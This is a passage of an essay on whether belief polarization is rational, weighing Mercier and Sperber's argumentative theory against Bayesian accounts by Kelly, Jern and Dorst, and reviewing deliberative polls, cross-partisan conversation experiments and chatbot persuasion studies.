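As discussed in the previous section, finding fault with an argument should only cancel its effect. Most of the evidence suggests that it does less than that, and that people who object to an argument still move slightly towards its conclusion. There is therefore much less backfire to explain. Nora, who read two studies of a handgun ban and came away certain that it worked, would be unusual in these experiments. A more typical canvasser would have complained about the unwelcome study just as much and ended the evening with nearly the same opinion as before.

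Mercier should therefore put less blame on newspapers and television for giving people arguments they can't answer back to, but his account of like-minded groups looks stronger. If people move a little towards whatever arguments they hear, two groups that hear different arguments will drift apart even if nobody rejects anything. Coppock himself thinks that the distance between groups probably comes mainly from party cues and from hearing different information. The neighbours who learned new reasons from each other for closing their street to cars are a similar case. People who disagree may grow further apart because they rarely hear each other's arguments, even if hearing them would not bring them much closer.

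It is less clear whether parallel movement also supports Mercier's claim that people evaluate arguments fairly. One result in his favour is that people in the death penalty experiment rated the unwelcome report as worse, yet changed their beliefs about deterrence as much as the other side did. We would expect this if they took in the evidence first and thought of objections afterwards. In that case, people's ratings of a study may reflect their objections more than how far it convinced them.

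Mercier also expects listeners to be demanding, but people who move a little towards every argument don't seem to be. Paul's article won over some readers even though Coppock describes it as short of strong evidence. Guess and Coppock's gun graphs came from a study that didn't exist, and one version showed the reverse of the other, though people who saw them had no way of knowing that. But most of these experiments didn't compare a strong argument with a weak one for the same conclusion, so they show that people are open to persuasion but little about whether they are good at judging arguments.

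Mercier cites other research in which good arguments changed people's minds much more than weak ones, at least on issues they cared about. But his 2016 article lists as an open question whether our earlier beliefs bias us when we first hear an argument.

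## Can polarized people be updating their beliefs rationally?

Opposing evidence rarely drives people apart in experiments, but partisans criticise it more harshly than evidence they like, and over the years many of them end up far apart. Several philosophers and psychologists have argued that this can happen without anyone making a mistake. If they are right, even Nora, who came away from two equally flawed studies certain that a handgun ban works, may have reasoned well. To judge this, we need a standard for how much evidence should change a belief, and most people in the debate use Bayes' rule.

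### How much should a study change your mind?

A person's *credence* in a claim is how confident she is that it is true, from 0% to 100%. Bayes' rule tells her how to change it when she gets new evidence. She divides how likely she would be to see this evidence if the claim were true by how likely she would be to see it if the claim were false. The result is the *likelihood ratio*, and she multiplies her old odds by it to get her new ones.

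Suppose Ruth is 60% confident that a handgun ban reduces killings, which gives odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. She reads a study in which a ban reduced killings, and judges that this result is three times as likely if bans work as if they don't. Her odds triple to 4.5, so she is now about 82% confident. She then reads a study that found no effect, and judges that this result is three times as likely if bans don't work as if they do. Dividing her odds by three returns her to 60%.

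Adam starts at 40%. The same two studies raise his confidence to 67% and then lower it back to 40%. People who agree about what a study shows therefore change their beliefs in the same direction, as most people did in Coppock's experiments, and evenly mixed evidence leaves their beliefs where they started.

Now suppose each has time to check only one study properly, and each picks the unwelcome one. Ruth finds that the no-effect study compared towns that differed in many other ways, and rightly concludes that it shows nothing. She is left with only the favourable study, so she ends at 82%. Adam finds an equally serious flaw in the favourable study and ends at 18%. The gap between them has grown from 20 points to about 64, though neither invented a flaw or refused to read anything.

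### What if Ruth finds no flaw?

Suppose Ruth thinks, before she starts checking, that she has a 50% chance of finding a flaw. Under the usual form of Bayes' rule, her credence now must equal the average of the credences she might have afterwards, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Philosophers call this law *Reflection*. The idea is that if you expect to be more confident once you are better informed, you already have a reason to be more confident today.

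If finding a flaw would raise Ruth's confidence to 82%, finding none must lower it to about 38% to keep the average at 60%.

| | Before checking | Finds a flaw (50% chance) | Finds no flaw (50% chance) | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 60% | 82% | 38% | 60% |
| Adam | 40% | 18% | 62% | 40% |

A study that reached the wrong answer probably has a flaw, so if Ruth looks hard and finds none, the study is more likely to be right than she thought. For her confidence to fall all the way to 38%, a study that passes her checks has to count against the ban by a factor of about seven instead of three.

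If a hundred people like Ruth check the study and about half find a flaw, their average credence will still be 60%. Some of them will end up much further from Adam, but the two camps will not move further apart on average. If a camp reliably becomes more extreme by checking unwelcome studies, its members must be ignoring the searches that find no flaw or giving too much weight to the flaws they do find.

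The law limits skilled critics even more. If Ruth can find something wrong with 95% of studies, finding a flaw in this one should not raise her confidence above 63%, because a larger increase would push the average above 60% even if a failed search took her down to zero. Nora has this problem if she can find a fault in almost any study she dislikes.

### Looking harder at what surprises you

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly partly defends selective checking. He contrasts it with the attitude of a dogmatist, who reasons that since her belief is true, any evidence against it must be misleading and she can ignore it. Her beliefs may depend on which of two equally reliable experts she happened to visit first, which is clearly unreasonable. Participants in polarization experiments, by contrast, spend more time on unwelcome evidence instead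 of ignoring it.

Kelly illustrates the difference with Cebes, a character in one of Plato's dialogues, who hears Socrates argue that human beings have immortal souls. If Cebes says the argument must be bad because its conclusion is false, he has given no good reason to reject the argument. Suppose instead that he suspects a flaw, searches for it, and notices that a word changes its meaning halfway through. He would never have found this flaw if he had agreed with Socrates, but it is as good a reason to reject the argument as if a believer in immortal souls had found it.

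Polarized people may also disagree rationally because they know of different explanations for the same facts. Suppose a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour. A supporter assumes that the death penalty is the cause and looks no further. An opponent looks for another cause and finds a plausible one. She should now treat the figures as weaker evidence for the death penalty's effect than the supporter does, because how strongly a fact supports one explanation depends on which others you know about. Although they have seen the same figures, they have different evidence in a broader sense, and Kelly thinks each may be justified in their belief. He points out that scientists also work much harder to explain results that conflict with their theories than results that fit.

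But Kelly thinks this defence works only for people who don't know that their evidence is lopsided. If your only source of information about a man tells you everything bad about him and nothing good, it is reasonable to think badly of him until you learn what your source is doing. Similarly, people who know that they check unwelcome evidence more closely should be less confident in beliefs that may have benefited from this. Kelly is less sure that the defence works for people who filter their own evidence without realising it, because they are partly responsible for the filtering.

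This condition is harder to meet than it seems. Ruth can tell that her evidence is lopsided just by remembering that she checked one study and not the other, even if she has never read any psychology. Kelly's defence therefore applies to Nora only if it never occurred to her that she had read just the summary of the study she liked.

### Disagreeing about something else

People can also diverge without checking anything if they disagree about another fact that affects what the evidence means. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of two spectators, Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she becomes more confident that he is the better player, while Bob thinks Jones is playing white and becomes more confident in Jones.

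They apply the idea to the death penalty experiment of 1979. In their example, Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and also 80% sure that most experts think it doesn't. She assumes that researchers' opinions influence their results. If the experts are right, 90% of studies will reach the right answer. If they are wrong, their bias will offset the evidence, and studies will be equally likely to come out either way. Two studies will therefore disagree 50% of the time if the experts are wrong, but only 18% of the time if they are right. When Alice reads one study on each side, she should become more confident that the experts are wrong. Because she thinks most experts deny that the death penalty deters murder, her credence that it does rises from 80% to about 88%. Bob, who has the opposite opinions about both the death penalty and the experts, falls from 20% to about 12%.

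Alice is not being dogmatic, because two studies that both found no deterrence would have lowered her credence to about 54%. She also obeys Reflection, because before seeing the studies she couldn't have known they would disagree, and her expected credence was 80%.

Jern and colleagues say only that the experiment cannot rule out that the students thought like this. Their model also gets one detail of the results wrong. It predicts that supporters who read the unwelcome study second would become less sure, but they became slightly firmer. When Jern and colleagues tried random probabilities in the kinds of situation where rational divergence is possible, it occurred in about 5% to 12% of cases.

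Distrust of researchers is common in some disputes. Someone who thinks scientists are honest will take a study in favour of vaccines as evidence that vaccines are safe, while someone who thinks scientists fake their results may take it as further proof of the faking. *Rational Irrationality* (2016) applies this kind of model to beliefs about climate change. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, a paper in the philosophy of science, shows that even an endless stream of shared evidence doesn't guarantee that ideally rational people will avoid polarization.

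But these accounts take people's background beliefs as given. Bayes' rule specifies how Alice should update given her belief that the experts are biased, but not whether she should have held that belief in the first place. A person can therefore update perfectly from an absurd starting point.

### An experiment where people ought to diverge

Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated an experiment by Jern and colleagues, using a sample of 314 Americans. Participants read about a patient with one of four invented diseases, two "allozedic" and two "hypozedic". They saw a chart of how common each disease was, with the allozedic type more common for some participants and the hypozedic type more common for the rest. They also learned that a test for the diseases was right 70% of the time.

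In one condition, everyone then saw two conflicting test results, one indicating an allozedic disease and the other a hypozedic disease. The researchers chose the results so that the allozedic disease was common and the hypozedic one rare in one group, and the reverse in the other. Each group should have concluded that the result for the rare disease was probably wrong, so the same results should have moved their beliefs further apart. Someone who began 65% sure that the disease was allozedic should have ended at about 83%, and someone who began at 35% should have ended at about 17%.

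About 45% of participants became more confident in their original opinion, compared with 31% of those who saw results that should have changed nothing. More people moved in the right direction, but on average they became hardly any surer than the comparison group. Another set of results, which should have made both groups less sure, did have a large effect. The answers best fitted a model of someone who can keep only two possibilities in mind at once.

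In a second study, 1,206 people judged the cause of a problem in their home state, such as acidic soil or a crop pest. Some read that fixing the problem would raise their taxes by 5% if it had one of the possible causes. The prospect of higher taxes made no reliable difference to how they used the evidence, and models that included wishful thinking fit worse than models without it. However, liberals and moderates were more inclined from the start to blame human activity for acidic soil and lakes.

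These results count against the idea that people will use any excuse to become more extreme, since the participants had a good excuse and mostly didn't use it. But an imaginary tax rise is a weak motive compared with party loyalty, and nobody in either study had already defended an opinion in public.

### Predicting your own polarization

People can often predict which way their opinions will go, but in the accounts of Kelly and of Jern and colleagues, people who are reasoning well can't. Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, describes moving to a liberal city to study while a friend, Dan, stayed behind and tended bar in a conservative town. Neither had a strong opinion on whether guns make people safer, but both could have guessed what they would think in five years. The philosopher G. A. Cohen was in a similar position in 1961, choosing between Harvard and Oxford. He had no view on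 a technical question about meaning, but he knew that most students at Oxford answered it one way and most at Harvard the other. His choice of university let him predict what he would come to believe, even though it was no evidence about who was right.

People can even make such predictions without knowing which camp they will join. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a critical essay on the website LessWrong, discusses someone who is undecided about two claims that Republicans accept and Democrats reject. If he thinks each is 50% likely and sees no connection between them, he should think it 50% likely that both are true or both are false. But he will become surer of this whichever party he joins. If he ends up 90% sure that each claim is true, or 90% sure that each is false, he will be 82% sure that both are true or both are false.

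These changes break the Reflection law, so if the law always applies to rational people, the people in these stories are not rational. Dorst thinks it doesn't always apply, because it assumes that a rational person can always tell what her evidence supports. He calls evidence *ambiguous* when a rational person should be unsure how to respond to it.

His main example is a word puzzle. Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string such as P _ A _ E T can be completed to make an English word (here, "planet"). The experimenter tosses a fair coin and gives her a solvable string if it lands heads and an unsolvable one if it lands tails. Suppose she finds a word in half of the solvable strings. Under the usual form of Bayes' rule, she should become certain of heads if she finds a word and lower her credence in heads to 33% if she doesn't. She will find a word a quarter of the time, so her average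 credence in heads will be 50%, as Reflection requires.

Dorst thinks this overlooks that when there is a word and she misses it, the string may still look like a word, and she should give some weight to that impression. In his model, her credence in heads should rise to 67% if she misses a word and drop to 33% only if there is no word, so her average credence is now about 58%. Her opinion moves towards the truth in every case, but on average it moves further when there is a word, because finding a word, unlike finding nothing, is clear evidence. She therefore expects to become more accurate and more confident of heads. Thomas, who gets a solvable string only if the coin lands tails, should expect to become more confident of tails.

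One objection is that if Haley can respond differently to the two kinds of failed search, she can tell them apart, and should become certain in both. Dorst replies that people can respond to a difference without being sure which case they are in, just as someone can be humble without knowing it. This is plausible, and his argument depends on it. If rational people could always tell what their evidence supports, Reflection would hold and nobody could rationally expect to polarize.

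If you look for a flaw in a study and find one, you know what to think, but if you don't, you may have missed something. Dorst argues that it makes sense to search where you are most likely to succeed, and that people are better at finding flaws in arguments against their own views, partly because learning to answer objections is part of becoming convinced. For example, a sceptic who is 25% confident that guns increase safety checks a study that says they do. Her confidence should fall to 20% if she finds a flaw, fall to 23% if she misses one, and rise to 26% if there is none, which averages out at about 24%. One check barely changes her confidence, which fits the failure of most experiments to detect polarization after people read a couple of studies, but the shifts add up over many checks. In Dorst's computer simulations, two groups that started at 50% and were good at finding flaws on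 opposite sides ended at about 60% and 39%.

### Did the word puzzles show what Dorst needed?

Dorst recruited 250 people online and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Some solved word puzzles like Haley's or Thomas's. The others saw marbles drawn from an urn, which gave them evidence that was sometimes weak but never ambiguous. Everyone judged how likely it was that each of four coin tosses had landed heads, and half of them had. Among those who did the puzzles, people in Haley's position ended up 58% confident of heads on average, and people in Thomas's position 36%. With the marbles, the figures were 55% and 48%. Both puzzle groups became more accurate overall, even though their opinions diverged.

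The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker. In Dorst's model, people who miss a word should be much more confident that there is one than people who had no word to find (67% compared with 33%). In the comparison he planned in advance, among participants who said they had found nothing, the averages were 42% and 39%, a gap that could be due to chance. Dorst then compared everyone who was less than 100% sure that there was a word, and found a statistically reliable gap (52% compared with 45%). He hadn't planned that comparison, and the gap is still much smaller than in his model.

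A simpler explanation is that people didn't lower their confidence enough after an unsuccessful search. The marbles make it unlikely that they underreact this much to all weak evidence, but they may find it especially hard to treat their own failure to find something as evidence. Ruth would make the same mistake if she found no flaw in an unwelcome study and stayed at 60%.

If Haley does hundreds of puzzles, her average credence in heads will be about 58%, and she will become almost certain that more than half of the coins landed heads. She could have predicted this at the start, when she thought it was a toss-up. Dorst's most surprising claim, which he proves, is that she can still expect each step to make her more accurate about the coins, even though the whole series makes her less accurate, as long as she forgets the letters of each puzzle as she goes along.

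It is hard to see why Haley can't correct for this at the end. In Dorst's model, someone in her position will have an average credence of 58% when half the coins land heads, and about 63% when 60% of them do. Anyone who knew this, including Haley, could work out from her 58% average that half the coins had landed heads. Dorst answers that she would have to assume she had responded rationally to each puzzle, which she can't be sure of. But she only needs to know roughly how people in her position usually respond, which Dorst's participants could learn from his results. She could then lower her estimate for the coins as a whole without knowing which ones she had got wrong.

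Dorst's excuse is stronger for real partisans, because nobody knows what share of the evidence about guns points each way, or how far a liberal education skews a person's search. But partisans usually know the direction of the skew, so Kelly's advice still applies, and they should be somewhat less confident than their arguments seem to warrant.

### How does this differ from the argumentative theory?

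Dorst lists Mercier and Sperber's 2017 book among the sources of the view he rejects, that people polarize because evidence doesn't constrain their beliefs enough. He also lists a later work by Mercier among those that criticise the research on human irrationality. Dorst is right to count Mercier and Sperber as opponents on one point, because they think people who reason alone often become surer than their evidence warrants. But they don't think a biased reasoner is malfunctioning.

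Dorst agrees with Mercier and Sperber that people look harder for flaws in unwelcome arguments, and cites their 2011 article as evidence that people are also better at finding flaws in those arguments. They disagree about why people look harder. For Mercier and Sperber, Ruth looks for flaws because she has an opinion to defend, and she stops once she has a good enough objection. In Dorst's account, she wants to know whether the ban works, so she checks the study she expects to learn the most from.

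Some evidence fits Mercier and Sperber's account better than Dorst's. Thinking about an issue makes people more extreme if they have already committed to an opinion, and it isn't clear why commitment should make their evidence more ambiguous. Dorst allows that social groups can reward people for looking for some flaws and not others, so he could explain part of this. He has more trouble explaining why people are confidently wrong about the bat-and-ball problem, which isn't ambiguous.

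The word puzzles support Dorst's view. Haley and Thomas have no opinion to defend and nobody to persuade, so Mercier and Sperber's theory gives no particular reason to expect their beliefs to diverge. Dorst can also explain why people tend to polarize more over evidence that is complicated or mixed, though Mercier and Sperber could answer that such evidence is easier to argue with.

A good way to compare the accounts would be to give partisans a study whose conclusion they dislike and which independent reviewers have judged sound but not conclusive. Half would read it quickly, and half would have an hour to look for flaws. If people are searching for the truth, those given an hour should end up closer to the study's conclusion than the quick readers, because they will have looked hard and found few flaws. If people are defending what they already believe, those given an hour should find more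 objections, even if they are weak, and end up less convinced than the quick readers.

### Do people allow for one-sided selection?

The Reflection law also applies to arguments that other people choose for us. Anna was one of the neighbours who went from mild to strong support for closing their street to cars after they pooled their reasons. She knew before they met that her friends liked the plan. If she had expected to hear about four new reasons of roughly that quality, she learned nothing she hadn't already allowed for, and she should have stayed mildly in favour. She should have become more confident only if their reasons were better than she expected, and less confident if they were worse. Dorst observes that a poor argument for a claim can be a reason to doubt the claim, because its supporters may have nothing better.

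He nevertheless thinks that people can rationally expect friendly arguments to persuade them. Good arguments are often easier to recognise than bad ones, because bad arguments tend to circulate only if they sound good. In his example, someone who is 50% confident in a claim and is about to hear an argument for it should expect to end up at about 53%. This might excuse a small shift, but it doesn't seem enough to explain a discussion that turns mild supporters into strong ones.

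Experiments suggest that many people hardly allow for the way the evidence they see was selected. In a 2020 study, the economist Benjamin Enke asked participants to estimate an average from a biased selection of the relevant numbers. A substantial share of them just averaged the numbers they saw, and many seem not to have thought of the missing ones. The task was far removed from politics, but it is a purer test because participants had no side to defend. The result suggests that Anna's mistake, if she made one, may have little to do with wanting the plan to succeed.

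In a 2022 article, the philosopher Endre Begby argued that polarization, whether within a group or between groups, doesn't have to result from irrational individuals. He thinks that when there is a lot of misinformation, joining an *echo chamber*, a group whose members mostly hear their own side, may be a person's best protection, even if echo chambers are bad for the community as a whole. This is a reasonable defence of listening to people you trust, but it doesn't remove the need to allow for what they leave out. Anna's friends, for example, told her nothing false, but she heard mostly one side because of who was in the room.

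## What happens when polarized people argue with opponents?

If Anna's problem was that nobody in the room opposed closing the street, her views should improve when she argues with people who want to keep the cars. The argumentative theory predicts this improvement under certain conditions.

### What the theory requires

For a discussion to be constructive, people must disagree and be able to answer each other. Mercier adds that they must share some incentives, or they have no reason to be constructive. It is enough that everyone would be better off with more accurate beliefs.

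Sarah and Martin meet these conditions because they disagree, can talk, and will both have to live in the apartment. Two candidates in a television debate disagree and can answer each other, but neither gains by admitting that the other is right.

Groups that discuss logic puzzles find the right answer more often than people working alone, but questions like immigration policy have no agreed answer to score against. Researchers have therefore rarely measured accuracy, and have mostly measured whether opponents' opinions move closer together and whether they dislike each other less. Neither change shows that their views became more accurate, because opponents can agree on a mistake, or like each other more and remain just as wrong.

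### America in One Room

In a *deliberative poll*, researchers survey a random sample of citizens, bring them together to discuss the issues, and survey them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one called "America in One Room". In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas. A control group of 844 answered the same questions but received no information and held no discussions.

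The participants read briefing papers that gave the best arguments for and against 47 policy proposals. They discussed the proposals in groups of about 13, each with a trained moderator, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. They rated every proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) on confidential questionnaires, and the groups took no votes.

The two parties started far apart on 26 of the proposals. At least 15% of each party had chosen the most extreme rating, at opposite ends of the scale, and most other members leaned toward their own party's end. The table gives average ratings for six of the 26, before and after the weekend.

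| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act ("Obamacare") | 1.9 → 1.8 | 7.5 → 5.7 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |

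The parties ended up closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. On 20, they moved clearly closer than the control group did, or ended up on the same side. The gap grew slightly on the Green New Deal.

The averages for Democrats and Republicans moved in the same direction on 19 of the 26 proposals, so these changes were mostly not compromises. Both parties became more favourable to refugees, and Republicans moved further. Both became more sceptical of the savings bond, and Democrats moved further. This is what Mercier and Sperber would expect if one side had the better arguments. It also resembles the parallel movement that Coppock found, except that the party with further to go usually moved more. This may be partly because someone who already rates a proposal 9 out of 10 has little room to move up.

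Fishkin and colleagues suggest that balanced arguments didn't cancel out because partisans had formed their views by hearing one side, so the other side's arguments were newer to them. This is also why the ten neighbours moved to the middle when they pooled their reasons about the street.

Participants also came to dislike the other party less, though they still rated it low. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings hardly changed. Ratings rose most among participants who had started with the most extreme opinions.

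### Was it the discussion?

The control group had neither briefing papers nor discussion, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Fishkin and colleagues point to earlier deliberative polls in which people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. Mercier also cites evidence that discussion has an effect beyond that of new information.

Even so, the discussions in Dallas were unlike ordinary arguments. The moderators tried to make sure each group covered the competing arguments in the briefing papers, and they asked for other arguments too. Groups could also send questions to neutral fact-checkers. In Mercier and Sperber's theory, opponents supply the arguments that a one-sided reasoner has missed, but in Dallas the staff did some of this work. The moderators don't seem to have pushed their own opinions, since more than 90% of participants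 strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to do so.

The experiment also doesn't show that people changed their minds because they heard better arguments. Many participants talked about relatives or acquaintances who were in the country illegally. A Republican who softened on immigration may have learned something important about how the policy works, or just felt sorry for someone.

### Did the changes last?

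The researchers surveyed both groups again in July 2020, ten months later. They combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average had fallen from 4.3 to 3.2 over the weekend, but by July it had risen to 4.0. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that the long-term effects on policy opinions "appear to wash out" compared with the control group. Feelings about the other party had also largely returned to what they had been.

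Yet shortly before the 2020 election, 60% of participants said they would vote for Joe Biden and 31% for Donald Trump, compared with 45% and 41% in the control group. Participants had been slightly more liberal from the start, which accounts for some of the difference. To adjust for this, the researchers used the control group to predict each participant's vote from what they had said before the weekend. Participants with moderate policy views were still more likely to favour Biden than predicted. The researchers attribute this partly to the leftward shift over the weekend. They also find that participants were more likely to vote because they followed the campaign more closely and knew more about politics.

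This may be good for democracy, but it isn't a lasting reduction in polarization. The participants went home to a bitter election campaign and to the people they usually talked to. Mercier and Sperber would expect their old opinions to return there. But those opinions would also have returned if the participants had just been going along with the mood of an enjoyable weekend.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that fading doesn't matter if the purpose is to find out what an informed public would recommend. That is reasonable, but fading is still a problem for anyone who hopes that a weekend of argument will change how partisans think.

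### Like-minded and mixed groups

Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023), in *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*, directly compared mixed groups, the only kind in Dallas, with like-minded groups, the only kind in the Colorado experiment. They recruited 724 supporters of the Labour and Conservative parties in England and showed them a five-minute video about the government's plan to tighten the rules on asylum. Most then discussed the plan on Zoom for half an hour in groups of six to eight. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups of their own party's supporters or to groups with equal numbers from each party. A facilitator asked everyone for an opinion and then intervened only to keep the conversation going.

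On a scale from 0 to 10, Conservatives in like-minded groups became 0.5 points more favourable to the plan than Conservatives in mixed groups. Labour supporters in like-minded groups became 0.7 points less favourable than those in mixed groups. So the gap between the parties grew by more than a point relative to the mixed groups, even though it was already almost six points wide.

Hobolt and colleagues measured dislike by subtracting people's rating of the other party from their rating of their own, both out of 100. This difference grew by 2 points in like-minded groups and shrank by 3 in mixed ones. The effect was reliable for Labour supporters but could be due to chance for Conservatives. The researchers tentatively suggest that people whose party is out of power have more need to think badly of their rivals.

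The mixed groups show that arguing with opponents can reduce dislike without briefing papers or an active moderator. The evidence that it brings opinions closer is weaker. Another 66 people watched the video and answered the questions without discussion, and their overall support for the plan changed about as much as in the mixed groups. This comparison group was small, but the result suggests that half an hour with opponents did little to narrow the disagreement. Discussion mainly changed opinions in the like-minded groups, whose members hardened their views.

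Like-minded groups don't always polarize. In *Does enclave deliberation polarize opinions?*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) found that people with anti-immigrant attitudes became more tolerant even when they discussed immigration only with each other. They learned about as much as people in mixed groups. Grönlund and colleagues credit the discussion rules, which followed the norms of deliberation. Hobolt and colleagues agree that such rules may explain why the results differ. Their own experiment left out such rules because ordinary conversations don't have them.

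This weakens the claim that people need opponents but doesn't refute it. Rules that make people consider both sides can partly replace an opponent, just as asking people for reasons against their answers made them less overconfident. Like-minded groups may also have an advantage that Mercier and Sperber overlook. *Talking with like-minded people* suggests that people who find it hard to face political disagreement can take part more easily among those who agree with them.

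Opponents don't always end up closer together in deliberative polls either. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) examined two online polls covering 32 countries, with 6,342 participants in one and 1,529 in the other. It measured how much people changed places relative to one another, as when one of a proposal's strongest supporters ended up in the middle or among its opponents. Participants changed places more than people who only answered surveys did, on 97% of questions in one poll and 93% in the other. But their opinions sometimes converged and sometimes spread out, depending on the issue. Discussion changed people's minds, but we cannot judge its quality by whether everyone came to agree.

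### Conversations between two strangers

Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls that typically lasted about 12 minutes and asked them to describe their perfect day. All 478 people in the first experiment spoke to a supporter of the other party, but the researchers told only some of them so. Those who were told rated the other party's voters 9 points warmer afterwards on a 100-point scale than those who weren't. Three months later, the difference had disappeared.

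In a second experiment, with 338 people, some pairs discussed what they liked about their own party or disliked about the other. These conversations had no reliable effect on warmth towards the other party's voters. People who explained what they liked about their own party felt less listened to than people who talked about their perfect day.

This experiment is a poor test of the argumentative theory, and it doesn't show that arguing with opponents is useless. The people who became friendlier weren't arguing. Those who talked about politics had nothing to decide together and no particular reason to find out who was right. They were saying why they liked their party, which is closer to introducing yourself than to solving a problem. Santoro and Broockman chose the topic because party preference was the one thing they knew each pair disagreed about, whereas Democrats and Republicans often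 agree on particular policies. They recommend that future research look at conversations about specific issues.

People who discussed what they disliked about the other party became more convinced that talking across party lines is important. They also expressed somewhat more moderate policy views, though this could be due to chance. *The role of topic choice in cross-partisan conversations* notes that recent studies disagree about whether people should confront political differences or avoid them.

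### Do people learn facts from opponents?

The experiment that comes closest to measuring accuracy is less encouraging. In *Talking across the Aisle*, Braghieri, Schwardmann and Tripodi had Democrats and Republicans discuss policy-relevant facts over video. People had more to learn from supporters of the other party, presumably because they already knew much of what their own side knew. But they found it harder to extract knowledge from opponents, and tended to learn less from them than from allies.

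This seems to contradict the theory, which says that people reason best with someone who disagrees. One possible reply is that facts are often hard to argue about. If you tell me that crime fell last year, you probably can't prove it during a video call, so I have to decide whether I trust you. Arguments help when trust is missing, but only if the speaker has some. This reply would be more convincing if people learned more from opponents on questions they could work out together. Researchers could test this by giving pairs from opposite parties some questions that depend on memory and others that depend on reasoning. They could also pay half the pairs for correct answers, to see whether a shared interest in being right makes people listen to opponents more.

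The conversations did reduce dislike. CIVICA, a network of European universities, reports in its article on the experiment, *Bridging the divide*, that the effect was still present three months later, unlike the effect of the conversations about a perfect day. People also enjoyed talking to opponents as much as talking to allies, although they had expected to enjoy it less.

### Arguing with a chatbot

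Mercier thinks people often fail to change their minds because they think of objections that nobody answers. Human opponents leave many objections unanswered because they get tired, change the subject or don't know the answer. A chatbot can reply to every objection for as long as the person wants to continue. These conversations can also take place without a moderator or a group of new friends, so researchers can mostly isolate the effect of the replies.

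In his 2025 encyclopedia article, Mercier writes that discussions with a chatbot can have large and lasting effects on attitudes. He cites Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), who reported in *Science* that conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Conspiracy theories are a demanding test because their believers often have answers ready for the obvious objections. Mercier also cites a 2021 study he conducted with Sacha Altay and others, in which information from a chatbot improved people's attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines.

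These results fit Mercier's claim, but they also fit the simpler explanation that people move towards whatever evidence they see and a chatbot can show them a lot of it. Researchers could easily use a chatbot to distinguish the two explanations by giving everyone the same arguments and letting only half of them raise objections, the test suggested earlier for experts on vaccination. They could also have the chatbot argue for a false claim, which should persuade far fewer people if listeners are as demanding as the theory says.

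Even a clear success in these chatbot experiments would support only part of the theory. They test how people respond to a chatbot's answers, not whether two opponents with something at stake can correct each other. The chatbot has nothing at stake, and nobody needs it to change its mind.

### How often do people argue like this?

These experiments included only people who agreed to take part, and many did not. Of 7,756 people who completed Santoro and Broockman's first questionnaire, 986 entered the online conversation room and 478 started a conversation. Some dropped out because of technical problems or timing, but others may have had little interest in talking to an opponent. Hobolt and colleagues' participants were almost twice as likely as the general population to have a degree, and two to three times as likely to discuss politics regularly with friends. Participants in the Dallas weekend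 were also somewhat better educated than the control group. We don't know how the people who didn't take part would have behaved.

Most people who discuss politics choose to do so with people they expect to agree with. The participants in *Talking across the Aisle* preferred to talk to their own side because they thought opponents would be less informative and less pleasant. They were wrong about how unpleasant these conversations would be, but people who avoid them cannot find that out.

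The shared interest in being right may be the hardest condition to meet. Someone who is wrong about how much the rent is will soon have to pay the actual amount. But a voter who is wrong about a handgun ban has only one vote among millions, so her mistake will probably not change the outcome. As Fishkin and colleagues point out, this leaves her little reason to study the issue or weigh the arguments. In a group of 13, her opinion counts for more, and she may have to explain it to someone who will ask questions.

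Fishkin and colleagues hope to reach more people through online discussions with an automated moderator, which would avoid the cost of hotels and travel. This could make it much easier for opponents to meet and answer each other, but the freedom to change one's mind in private would be harder to reproduce. The voters in Dallas could concede points on a confidential questionnaire without anyone at home knowing, whereas if Nora debates the rival canvasser in front of voters, either of them can lose support by conceding a point.

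## Does Mercier think ordinary people are irrational?

If Nora refuses to concede a good point in front of voters, she may be wrong about guns and still be acting sensibly, because she could lose the council seat by conceding. Mercier thinks a lot of apparent irrationality is like this. Over the years he has come to defend ordinary people more firmly, and some of his harsher early statements don't fit well with what he says now.

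### What he has said since 2011

Mercier and Sperber ended their 2011 article by saying that reasoning doesn't reliably produce rational beliefs and decisions, and that in some cases it "may even be detrimental to rationality". But they thought it did its own job very well, so they denied that it was "a profoundly flawed general mechanism". Mercier made both points in a piece for the website Edge that April, saying that confirmation bias is "not a flaw of reasoning" but leads people to "very bad decisions" and "crazy beliefs".

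In a podcast interview (You Are Not So Smart, *Transcript*), Mercier describes an experiment that shows how reasoning can do harm. Researchers asked people to imagine that they could buy a heavily discounted holiday in Hawaii after an exam. People who learned that they had passed tended to buy it as a reward, and those who learned that they had failed tended to buy it as a consolation. People who didn't yet know their result tended to turn it down. They would have wanted the holiday either way, but they had no single reason that justified buying it.

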